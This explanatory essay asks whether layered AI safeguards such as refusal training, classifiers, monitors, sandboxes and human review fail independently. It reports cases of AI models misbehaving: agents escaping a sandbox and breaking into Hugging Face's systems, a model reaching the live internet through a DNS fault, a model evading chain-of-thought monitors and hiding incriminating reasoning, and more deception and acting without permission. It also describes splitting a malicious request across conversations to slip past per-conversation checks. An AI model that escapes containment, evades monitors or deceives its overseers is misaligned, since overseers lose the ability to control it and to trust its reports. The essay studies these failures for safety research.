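# Testing claims that layered AI safety measures work together

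## What is claimed when safety measures are layered

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several safety measures, arranged so that serious harm follows only if all of them fail. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the practice because any single safeguard can fail. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. A developer who wants a high level of safety therefore has to combine several imperfect measures. Good test results for each measure on its own do not show whether the combination achieves that level.

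A *layer* is a single safety measure, such as the training that teaches a model to refuse, a filter on its inputs, a monitor, a closed computing environment, or a human reviewer. A *miss* is a case that a layer should have stopped but did not. A *composition claim* is a statement about what several layers achieve together.

### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a man opens an account, says he is a security consultant, and asks GPT-6 Astra to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's remote-login software and write a program that exploits it. OpenAI, which released Astra in September 2026, rates the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so Astra may be able to do what he asks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards against such a request.

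The first layer is the model's own training. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts built to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers, which are separate programs, also score the exchange for signs of abuse. Some read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. If OpenAI already assesses the account as high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring uses more context. Offline detection looks for abuse afterwards so that the company can disrupt it.

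An agent, a model that carries out actions such as running commands, faces more layers. A further system of classifiers checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop the task. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before work continues. This review is a real safeguard if the danger is a model that oversteps its instructions and the user is honest, but the supposed consultant will approve his own attack. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, has a similar weakness. It may keep the agent off the hospital's network, but the man can still copy the finished program and run it elsewhere. OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers, and a layer that protects against one may not necessarily protect against the other. The number of layers in a diagram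 is therefore a poor guide to how many a given attacker has to beat.

All of them can miss. The man might cut the job into small, innocent-looking questions and put them in separate conversations, a trick that Bengio and colleagues list among the known jailbreaks. The model then finds nothing to refuse in any one question. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time finds nothing to flag, and for the same reason. (OpenAI reports that it has improved its safeguards' handling of context across conversations, which is aimed at just this sort of evasion.)

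### The Swiss cheese picture and who relies on it

The usual picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who proposed it in 1990 to explain accidents in complex systems. Each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its holes are the conditions under which it fails. The holes constantly change in size and position, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from an operator's slip, and others come from conditions that lie dormant for months, such as two drugs in similar packaging on neighbouring pharmacy shelves. Safety specialists use the picture in aviation, medicine, oil drilling and computer security, though critics complain that people apply it too broadly and with too little else to support it. Their complaint is understandable, because the picture shows that holes may fail to line up but not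 how often they line up.

AI developers openly rely on defence in depth. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as a strategy that developers were adopting to limit the effect of any one safeguard's failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safety work as defence in depth and lists model alignment (training meant to keep the model to its intended behaviour), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind's account of its technical approach to safety also appeals to defence in depth when discussing misuse.

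The 2026 edition of the international report includes a Swiss cheese diagram, captioned with the claim that layering flawed techniques can give much stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues compare the strategy with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective but which together can cut the risk of infection substantially. They define defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, the others still work. Because this definition requires independence, whether a system with a particular filter and monitor has defence in depth is an open question until someone establishes that the two are independent of each other.

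### Benefit, independence, sufficiency

Someone who says that layers work together may mean any of three things. The *benefit claim*, the weakest, is that the stack fails less often than its best single layer. The *independence claim* is that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely, so the stack's failure rate is the product of the layers' failure rates. The *sufficiency claim* is that the stack keeps failures below a stated target. A decision to release a model depends on this last claim.

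An invented example shows how these claims differ. A tester sends 1,000 attacks at a system with two layers. Each layer, on its own, misses 100 of them. The target is for at most one of the 1,000 attacks to succeed. If the layers are independent, the second misses a tenth of the 100 attacks that get past the first, so ten get past both. Setting aside chance variation, the tester might find any of the following results.

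| Attacks that get past both layers | Benefit claim | Independence claim | Sufficiency claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | false | false | false |
| 60 | true | false | false |
| 10 | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false, but on the safe side | true |

With 60 joint misses, the developer can truthfully say that a second layer cut successful attacks by 40%, which is evidence of benefit. But 60 is six times the number that independence predicts, so the same result refutes a claim that the layers are independent. With ten joint misses, the layers are independent, but the system still lets through ten times as many attacks as the target allows. The single joint miss in the last row would come from layers that cover one another's gaps better than independent layers do. Independence between imperfect layers implies benefit, but sufficiency implies neither independence nor benefit, because one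 layer might meet the target alone while the rest add nothing.

*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered controls on generative AI, contains a proof that a stack of layers does no worse than its best layer. An attack that gets past all the layers has got past each of them, so joint misses cannot outnumber the best layer's misses. The proof does not require the layers to fail independently. But it does not guarantee that stacking brings a benefit, and the first row of the table is consistent with it. For a benefit, some other layer must catch at least one attack that the best layer misses. The proof also takes each layer's misses as fixed, whereas a human reviewer's misses may change when other layers are added. Bengio and colleagues report that human overseers tend to trust AI systems more than they should. A reviewer who knows that a filter has already screened the material may check it less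 carefully, and then the stack could do worse than the reviewer working alone.

The proposal calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write, defend and test software, also warns against assuming that redundant layers are independent. Training and monitoring, for example, are separate layers, but both act on the same model, so a new model can change the miss rates of both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that it has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during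 sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. These results do not prove that the two layers miss the same cases, but they do mean that an old measurement of the monitor cannot be assumed to hold for the new stack.

OpenAI makes a sufficiency claim when it says it believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The 91.5% refusal rate it publishes alongside this claim reflects only the model's training. OpenAI says the jailbreak results in the system card measure one layer of the safety stack, and that classifiers make the attacks much more difficult in production, but it gives no figure for the classifiers' effect. The sufficiency claim could still be true, since other layers may stop what the model fails to refuse. But even a perfect refusal score on a fixed set of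 prompts would be evidence only about refusals on those prompts. Sufficiency is also hard to judge without a defined target, and Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative threshold.

### Ten layers that each fail one time in ten

A calculation by Dung and Mai shows how much the benefit of layering depends on measures failing independently. They compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. Each of the ten is ten times as likely to fail as the single technique. But suppose each is meant to prevent harm by itself, so that harm occurs only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than with the single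 technique.

Suppose instead that the ten layers are perfectly dependent, so that if one fails, they all fail. The probability of harm is then 0.1. Nine of the layers add no protection, and the stack is ten times as likely to allow harm as the single technique it was supposed to improve on.

The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, even though the individual layers are the same in both cases. A tester who measured the ten layers separately, however carefully, would get 0.1 for each layer in both cases and could not tell which stack they had tested.

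Layers can be far from perfectly dependent and still lose most of the protection that independence would give. Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, a *common cause*, a single condition that makes several layers fail at once, defeats all ten. In the other ninety-nine cases, suppose the layers fail independently, at a rate that keeps each layer's overall failure probability at 0.1. The stack then fails with a probability of about 0.01, so the ten layers together are no more reliable than the single technique offered at the start. Adding an eleventh layer open to the same common cause would hardly change the figure.

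*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the same rule for multiplying miss rates and complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth may be hard to state because it depends on the other layers. A layer that misses one case in ten cuts the stack's failures tenfold if it is independent of the others, but doesn't reduce them if it misses every case the others miss. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many causes of failure. If they are right, the layers in real stacks are some way from independent.

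### Falsifiable, false and tested

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific statement must be *falsifiable*, meaning that it excludes some possible observation. "All swans are white" excludes a black swan, and Newton's law of gravitation excludes a brick that flies upwards when released. Popper contrasted such statements with psychoanalysis, which he faulted for being able to explain whatever a patient did because it ruled nothing out. In his view, a hypothesis earns credit by making risky predictions that come true.

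A falsifiable claim may still be true, so the word is not a criticism. The statement about swans is false, but the prediction about the brick is also falsifiable, and bricks continue to fall. A claim can also be falsifiable before anyone has tested it. For example, a developer might claim that, of 10,000 attacks on a published list, no more than one will get past all the layers of a named system. A count of 50 would contradict that claim, so it is falsifiable even if nobody ever tries the attacks. Showing that it is false takes more work. Just as a physicist would check that the brick was not hanging from a hidden string, a tester would have to check that every layer was switched on.

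All three composition claims can meet Popper's standard if whoever makes them names the layers, the cases and, for sufficiency, the target. In the example with 1,000 attacks, the benefit claim rules out a result of 100 joint misses, and the sufficiency claim rules out any result above one. The independence claim is the riskiest because whoever makes it must predict about ten joint misses before the trial begins, so a result near ten would give it considerable support. A developer who claims only that the system has several layers of protection rules out none of the four results in the table.

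## How a vague claim about layers escapes refutation

Most developers go further than saying that a system has several layers of protection. They add that the layers are robust, or diverse, or that they reinforce one another. Those words sound like predictions. To find out whether they are, one has to ask what result would make the speaker take them back, and there are at least six common ways of ensuring that no result would. The invented system with two layers, each of which misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, shows how they work. (Few people do this on purpose. The example sentences below are the sort of thing anyone might write in the introduction to a technical document.)

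### Six ways to rule nothing out

Suppose a developer protects a model with a filter and a monitor and says, "We test every safeguard rigorously, and together they provide robust protection." A reader who asks for evidence will get a figure for each layer but none for the pair. Even if the monitor missed all 100 attacks that the filter missed, the claim would not be refuted, because it doesn't specify how well the two should perform together. Real announcements mix such claims with checkable ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the three as reinforcing one another. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely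 breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. A log could show that OpenAI had missed either deadline, but both deadlines concern monitoring, and no figure accompanies the claim that the three measures reinforce one another.

A developer can report a joint figure without saying how well each layer performs alone. In the invented system, the claim "Our layered defences cut successful attacks by 90%" is true if all 1,000 attacks succeed against an unprotected model and 100 get past the stack. But the filter alone also achieves a 90% cut, so the monitor may have contributed nothing, and readers can't tell that from the claim.

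The claim "the stack stops 99.9% of attacks" also doesn't state a *threat population*, which is the set of cases or attackers over which someone measures misses. Suppose that only one of 1,000 prompts collected from the internet gets past both layers, but a skilled attacker who studies the layers for a week gets past them in 600 of 1,000 attempts. The developer can reply that the 99.9% figure never covered such attacks, and nothing in the original claim contradicts the reply.

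A breach cannot refute the claim "No safeguard is perfect, so we keep adding layers", because the list of layers is open and any breach can be taken to show that the system needed one more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI says it rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. This is sensible engineering, but the episode did not test the general idea that enough layers will protect such a system, because nobody had said beforehand how many layers, or which ones, would be enough.

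A further way out is to count both a catch and a breach as support. In September 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports, a model in training exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment failed and monitoring worked, which looks like a success for layers. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox and gone on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took this as showing why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which also favours layers. Each inference is reasonable. But a single claim cannot gain from both outcomes, as a line of probability theory shows. If H is the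 claim and C is a catch, then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C).

Current confidence in a claim is an average of the confidence one would have after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so a catch and a breach cannot both raise it. Someone might be 60% sure that the layers work together and think a catch is 80% likely. If a catch would raise their confidence to 65%, a breach must lower it to 40%. The two incidents can both be informative only because they bear on different claims, one that this monitor adds something and the other that a sandbox alone is too little. People can also disagree about what counts as a catch. The model was already on the internet when the alert came, so every layer failed if the aim was to keep it off the internet, but together they succeeded if the aim was to prevent what it might do there.

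Finally, a claim can escape refutation because its terms describe how the layers were built, not when they fail. "The filter and the monitor are orthogonal safeguards" usually means that they read different material or use different methods. But a filter that reads prompts and a monitor that reads a network's activations may both miss requests in a rare language because neither team had examples of it. Even if the two layers share 60 misses where independence predicts ten, engineers can still call them "orthogonal" and "diverse" in this sense. The word "independent" can protect a claim in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it in a definition of defence in depth, and a writer can apply such a definition to a system without measuring anything.

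### Blaming the test

Putting numbers in a claim closes most of these exits, but one stays open. Suppose a developer predicts at most one joint miss in 1,000 attacks and a tester finds 50. The prediction never followed from the claim about the layers alone. It also needed the assumptions that every layer was running, that the attacks came from the agreed threat population, that whoever graded the outputs could tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, and that the version under test was the version in use. If H is the claim, A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and O is the predicted result, then

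(H and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ) implies O.

When O fails to appear, at least one item in the bracket must be false, but logic alone does not show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it in 1951 to all our beliefs about the world, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. A developer who answers "the monitor had crashed" is using it, and may well be right. A sceptic can use it too, by replying that if no attack got through, the attackers may not have been very good.

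People can always save a claim in this way, and sometimes should, so it helps to distinguish good rescues from bad ones. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a repair *progressive* if it predicts something new and the prediction comes true, at least in part. He called it *ad hoc* if it only removes the conflict with the evidence. Astronomers in the 1840s knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 the Berlin observatory found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later tried the same repair on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from the theory, and predicted a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. The prediction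 failed, but at least astronomers could test it by looking for the planet. If Le Verrier had added that Vulcan was invisible, he would have protected Newton's theory without risking a failed prediction.

The same test applies to the excuses for the 50 misses. If a crashed monitor caused them, a second trial with a working monitor should find no more than one. Calling the attacks unrealistic leads to a prediction only if the developer also says what makes an attack realistic, so that others can apply the rule to the next batch. The excuse that a test environment is never quite like the real thing fits any result, so anyone who accepts it for 50 misses would also have to accept it for 500.

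Adding a layer after a breach can also pass Lakatos's test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the agents' recorded activity with the new safeguards in place. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay could have failed, so it is better evidence than a promise to improve, but it is still weak because the engineers knew about the incident when they built the system. The September alert is closer to the prediction of Neptune, because the escape had not yet happened when OpenAI announced its 30-minute target in August. The alert came in half that time, though the two times may not be measured from the same starting point. One case cannot establish a rate, and this one is evidence of the monitor's speed, not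 of how often it misses escapes from the sandbox.

A less obvious way to rescue the claim is to replace it with a weaker one. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move after the motte-and-bailey castle, where people live in a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreat to a well-defended tower (the motte) when attacked. For example, a developer might say in a launch announcement that the system's independent layers make a serious failure vanishingly unlikely. A tester then reports 60 joint misses, when ten would be expected if the layers were independent. The developer answers that nobody claimed perfection, and that two layers are surely better than one. It is true that two layers are better than one, but that is the benefit claim, and the developer had announced the independence claim. Retreating to a weaker claim is fine if the evidence requires it. It becomes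 a problem if the developer repeats the stronger claim in the next announcement, or if a decision to release the model relied on the stronger claim and nobody reopens that decision.

### What the bumpers plan rules out

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, is a good test case because it states its central hypothesis outright. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay is about early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Bowman expects ordinary training to sometimes produce a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend. Under his plan, the developer audits the model by several methods in parallel. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. The developer also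 monitors the model after release, as a second set of bumpers, and returns to looking for a cause if a serious warning appears.

Bowman thinks it fairly likely that this loop will stop producing warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds. If it does, he thinks the resulting model is "very likely to be aligned in the relevant sense".

Observations could refute the first part. Bowman says a developer is unlikely to keep finding warning signs in round after round, and his plan tells a developer that does to change course and explain why alignment looks intractable. He gives no number for "reasonably small", so an optimist could keep asking for one more round for a long time, but repeated warning signs would clearly count against the claim.

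The second part is harder to refute. Someone would have to find a misaligned model that had passed every bumper. If monitoring after release detects one, that counts as another working bumper under the plan, and the loop starts again. If nobody detects it, there is no evidence against the claim. The remaining sources of evidence are actual harm and deliberate tests.

Bowman does propose deliberate tests, which leave his essay unusually open to refutation. He expects that "a half-dozen or so" bumpers can be set up so that no model of the relevant capability could subvert all of them. A single such model that subverted them all would refute this. Researchers who know every bumper would try to build a misaligned model that survives them all and still carries out a fake act of serious sabotage. If they succeed, he writes, this calls the bumpers' adequacy into question. If they fail, it gives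 "only indirect and contingent positive evidence", because many other possible misaligned models remain untested. He thus says in advance that one result would weaken his case and the other would support it only slightly.

A note to Anthropic's essay lists specific findings, each involving several layers, that would cast doubt on a whole suite of bumpers. One is evidence from a model's internals that it is reasoning carefully about how to evade several of the tests that measure only behaviour. Another is a model that plainly misbehaves in a honeypot, a staged opportunity to do wrong, while tools for inspecting its internals detect no problem.

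Most of the remaining vagueness is in the claim's qualifiers. Bowman wants "largely-independent" lines of defence but gives no number, so it is hard to say whether 15 or 40 shared misses would be too many. His claim covers models "in the relevant capability regime", and he expects it to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. He admits that telling when a developer has reached that point is not trivial. If a model got past all the bumpers, a defender of the claim could therefore conclude that the model must have been above the limit. Testers can rule out this reply by stating which models are below the limit before testing them.

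One of Bowman's supporting claims is that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is hard to refute because, with hindsight, one can nearly always describe a test that could have caught a given failure. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's long-running model produced failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, but these failures don't contradict the claim, because better evaluations could have captured them. They would have been relevant if Bowman had written that thorough testing *does* catch such cases and had named the tests.

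### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a defensible, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The form is promising for testing claims about layered measures because anyone stating the context has to say something about the threat population, and "acceptably safe" raises the question of what level is acceptable.

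In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it would make a safety case for training a new model, which extends the idea to a stage before deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure this would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if the company carried it out in full. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage of development to the next. At each stage the company assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This correctly applies the sufficiency claim to the whole stack.

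Parts of the policy rule out specific events. OpenAI believes that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, so if a model reaches the internet during training, containment has failed. The company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be isolated. Any success is easy to recognise. There is also evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a model, which makes it much more convincing than a review that never has. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to press on with tasks without asking permission, as thezvi recounts from press reports. But OpenAI withheld Astra because of a poor result on alignment, which is a single layer, so the decision tells us little about what the company would accept from the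 layers together.

OpenAI does not say how low the risk must be for the combined protections to count as sufficient, or which red-team result would show that they are insufficient. It describes defence in depth in general even more loosely, saying that when one layer fails, others help to prevent harm, limit the consequences, or alert the company so that it can intervene. An alert that arrives after the damage would satisfy the last of these. Read literally, the description is false only if the remaining layers do nothing useful. OpenAI could make it more precise without revealing secrets by stating which of the three outcomes it expects for each kind of harm, and how quickly.

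### Does a design principle have to be testable?

Engineers can reasonably follow a rule that nobody can refute. "Put a second barrier behind the first, and do not run both off the same power supply" is advice, so it is neither true nor false, but it may still be excellent. A field that waited for a tested theory before adopting any rule of thumb would build very little. This defense does not cover the claim that a system built by the rule is safe, which is true or false and which somebody may rely on. *SAGE*, the proposal for layered controls, observes this distinction when it calls independence an aspiration.

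People who study accidents have argued about the Swiss cheese model for some twenty years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews the criticisms and defends the model. Some critics find the model too vague to use because it gives no guidance on what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace, so practitioners have to supply their own interpretation. Others find it too simple. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that it assumes barriers are independent and treats the way the holes line up as partly random.

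In a 2006 paper that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, James Reason and his co-authors conceded that his Swiss cheese model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and that no crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject it. They added that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, called this the worst excuse an academic can give for a model. Larouzee and Le Coze disagree, and quote the poet Paul Valéry's remark that what is simple is always wrong and what is not simple is unusable. They value the model because it helps people with different training think together, and because it moves attention from the worker who made the last mistake to the organisation around him.

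That defence can itself be tested, and Larouzee and Le Coze report a study that counts somewhat against it. In 2005 Thomas Perneger showed the diagram, without any text, to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. They generally understood that a slice was a protective barrier and a hole a failure. Only half of them read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that repairing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier, which is the lesson AI developers take from the picture. Evidently, people who use the same diagram can understand it differently. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that such people may still work well with it, and they treat how this happens as a question for research.

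The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends the model more combatively in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He rejects Leveson's charge that the slices are dominoes under another name. When one domino falls, the next must fall, he argues, but in Reason's model one barrier's failure does not cause the next to fail, and the next will normally hold. Hopkins accepts in a footnote that real barriers are often not independent, but says this is "not the fault of the model". In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not.

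Hopkins is right that a diagram is not to blame for a badly run oil rig. But no accident could count against a model defended in this way. If the barriers hold, things went as the model describes, and if they all fail, they were not the barriers they should have been. Hopkins can accept this because he wants the model to help prevent accidents, which he argues requires learning from the past rather than predicting the future. We learn which failures were necessary for an accident, meaning it would not have happened without them, and then correct them. This is persuasive as an account of accident investigation. But a company that releases an AI model on the grounds that its safety layers are sufficient is making a prediction, and it needs a claim that could turn out wrong.

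### The pessimist's version

The opposite claim, "Against a capable enough AI system, all the layers will fail together", can be just as hard to refute. If the layers fail, the claim is confirmed, and if they hold, a pessimist can say the system was not capable enough, because only the result determines what "enough" means. A pessimist can also say that a model which stayed within its limits was hiding its abilities to gain trust. Models might do this, and Bowman names it as a threat to prepare for. But giving this explanation for every good result has the same fault as counting both the catch and the breach in favour of layers. If a breach would make the pessimist more confident, a failed attack must make him at least slightly less confident.

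Anthropic's essay gives a careful version of the worry. Bowman thinks that systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find exotic ways round the bumpers that no human adversarial test could have caught. Testing by human experts cannot rule this out, because the worry is about failures such tests would miss. It may still be true, and it is a reason for caution in applying results from today's models to more capable ones. A pessimist who wants to claim more than that can make the claim refutable in the same way as an optimist can, by specifying the capability, the layers and the success rate. For example, the pessimist could predict that a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without help will get past all four layers of a named system in at least half of 100 attempts. If the model succeeded only three times, the pessimist would have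 been wrong about that system.

There may still be a practical reason to prefer one of two untestable claims. If the pessimist is wrong, people go without some benefits during the delay, but if the optimist is wrong, the harm could be severe and irreversible. This is a reasonable argument about which mistake to risk, but it isn't evidence of how often the layers fail together.

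## Restating the claim as a prediction with numbers

The vague claim "We test every safeguard rigorously, and together they provide robust protection" becomes a prediction if its author fills in six blanks before the trial:

> We will run [layers and versions] against [threat population] and count [outcome]. We predict [number, with a margin] compared with [comparison]. We will withdraw the claim if [refuting result].

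### Filling in the blanks

For the invented system with a filter and a monitor, the first three blanks might read as follows. The layers are version 2.1 of the filter and version 1.4 of the monitor, at the settings customers get. The threat population is a random sample of 1,000 requests from a published collection of attempts to obtain malicious software. The outcome is that the user receives a working program, as judged by two graders who do not know which layers were on. Fixing these entries in advance makes it hard for a developer to complain that the attacks were unrealistic.

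The other three blanks depend on which composition claim the author has in mind.

| Claim | Comparison | Predicted joint misses in 1,000 | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The filter alone, which misses 100 | 50 or fewer, with up to 60 allowed for chance | More than 60 |
| Independence | The product of the two layers' miss rates | 10, with 4 to 17 allowed for chance | Fewer than 4 or more than 17 |
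| Sufficiency | A target of one in 1,000 | 1 or fewer, with up to 3 allowed for chance | 4 or more |

The benefit prediction is stronger than the bare benefit claim, which a single extra catch would satisfy. It requires the monitor to catch at least half of what the filter misses, so 80 joint misses would refute it even though the monitor had caught 20 attacks. A count of two joint misses would refute independence, even though it would be a good result for any developer. The sufficiency prediction is the easiest for an inadequate stack to pass. A stack that lets through three attacks in 1,000, three times the target, would still produce three misses or fewer about two times in three, so a pass is weak evidence until the sample is much larger.

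Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a similar form in *AI Sandboxes*. Anyone who tests an AI system in a bounded environment would have to state the environment, the assumptions, the interventions, the measuring procedure, the scenarios actually run, the property observed and the remaining uncertainty before drawing a conclusion about deployment. That conclusion could go only as far as the assumptions justify. They point out that a stated assumption gives a counterexample "a precise target", which partly answers the Duhem-Quine problem. For instance, if a robot's sensors miss a spike in force, the fault lies with the assumption about what the monitors can observe.

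Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, offers a version that software can read, with fields for the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a named attack, and a cryptographic hash ties the score to the exact model. The hash fills in the first blank well, because nobody can swap the version afterwards without being noticed. But both forms are for recording what a test found, and neither has a blank for the comparison or the refuting result, the two things an author is most tempted to choose after seeing the data.

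### Reference values for two layers

The *joint miss rate* is the share of cases that every layer in the stack misses. For two layers with miss rates p and q,

joint miss rate = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Here r is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is zero if the layers are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. When each layer misses 10% of attacks, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + r × 0.09. Independent layers therefore both miss 1% of attacks. At a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%, so nearly four times as many attacks get through as with independent layers. If the layers always miss the same attacks, r is 1 and the joint miss rate is 10%, the highest it can be.

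The *conditional miss rate* is the share of one layer's misses that a second layer also misses, so it equals the joint miss rate divided by the first layer's miss rate. In the three examples it is 10%, 37% and 100%. Testers can measure it directly by collecting the attacks that get past the filter and sending them to the monitor. It also measures what the second layer adds, which a correlation does not.

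A conditional miss rate should be reported with the second layer's ordinary miss rate. Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks, the monitor misses 2%, and 1% get past both. The monitor then misses 10% of the attacks that get past the filter, five times its usual rate. The filter misses 50% of the attacks that get past the monitor, also five times its usual rate. Both conditional rates are correct, but a developer who publishes only the 10% figure will make the stack look better than one who publishes only the 50% figure.

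### A cause that the layers share

A correlation says how far the misses overlap but not why. Reliability engineers have long used a simple explanation called the *beta-factor model*, which splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a common cause that disables every component at once, and the rest strike each component independently. For n layers that each miss a share p of cases,

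joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Suppose each layer misses 10% of cases and a tenth of those misses come from the shared cause. The shared part is then 1% of all cases and the separate part is 9%. Two layers together miss 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or 1.81%, and three miss 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.07%. (The sum is a slight simplification, and the exact figure for two layers is 1.82%.) Adding layers quickly shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged, so no number of layers brings the rate below 1%. The earlier example, in which a common cause in one case out of a hundred made a stack of ten layers no better than a single good technique, was also a beta-factor calculation, though it wasn't labeled as one.

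A single β can hide differences in how failures are discovered. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), on safety systems built from redundant channels, uses separate factors for failures detected by automatic diagnostics, those detected only by periodic tests, and those undetected until a real emergency. The β model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of a control system representative of a nuclear plant, relaxes this assumption with the Atwood model, in which some shocks disable a few components and others disable all of them. It warns that common-cause failures bypass redundancy, and that diversity reduces but never eliminates them.

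A shared cause of failure in an AI system is often in a component that a block diagram shows only once. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss a self-driving car whose safety monitor checks the planned manoeuvre against the same internal map that the planner used. If the perception software fails to see a pedestrian, the map won't include him, and the monitor will approve a manoeuvre that hits him. Singh and colleagues give the example of a stop command that has to wait in the same blocked message queue as the commands it should override. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, see the same danger in systems where one network both predicts the future and evaluates the proposed action.

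### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can miss the same cases even if they share no component. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why in 1985 with a model in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification. The model gives each input a difficulty, the probability that a newly written program will fail on it. Two programs fail independently on any given input, but inputs differ in difficulty, so both are more likely to fail on the harder ones.

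Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to catch, so that a layer misses each with probability 0.01, and the other 10% are hard, so that a layer misses each with probability 0.91. Each layer's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1, the familiar 10%. Two layers miss an easy attack together with probability 0.01² and a hard one with probability 0.91², so their joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.8281 = 0.0829.

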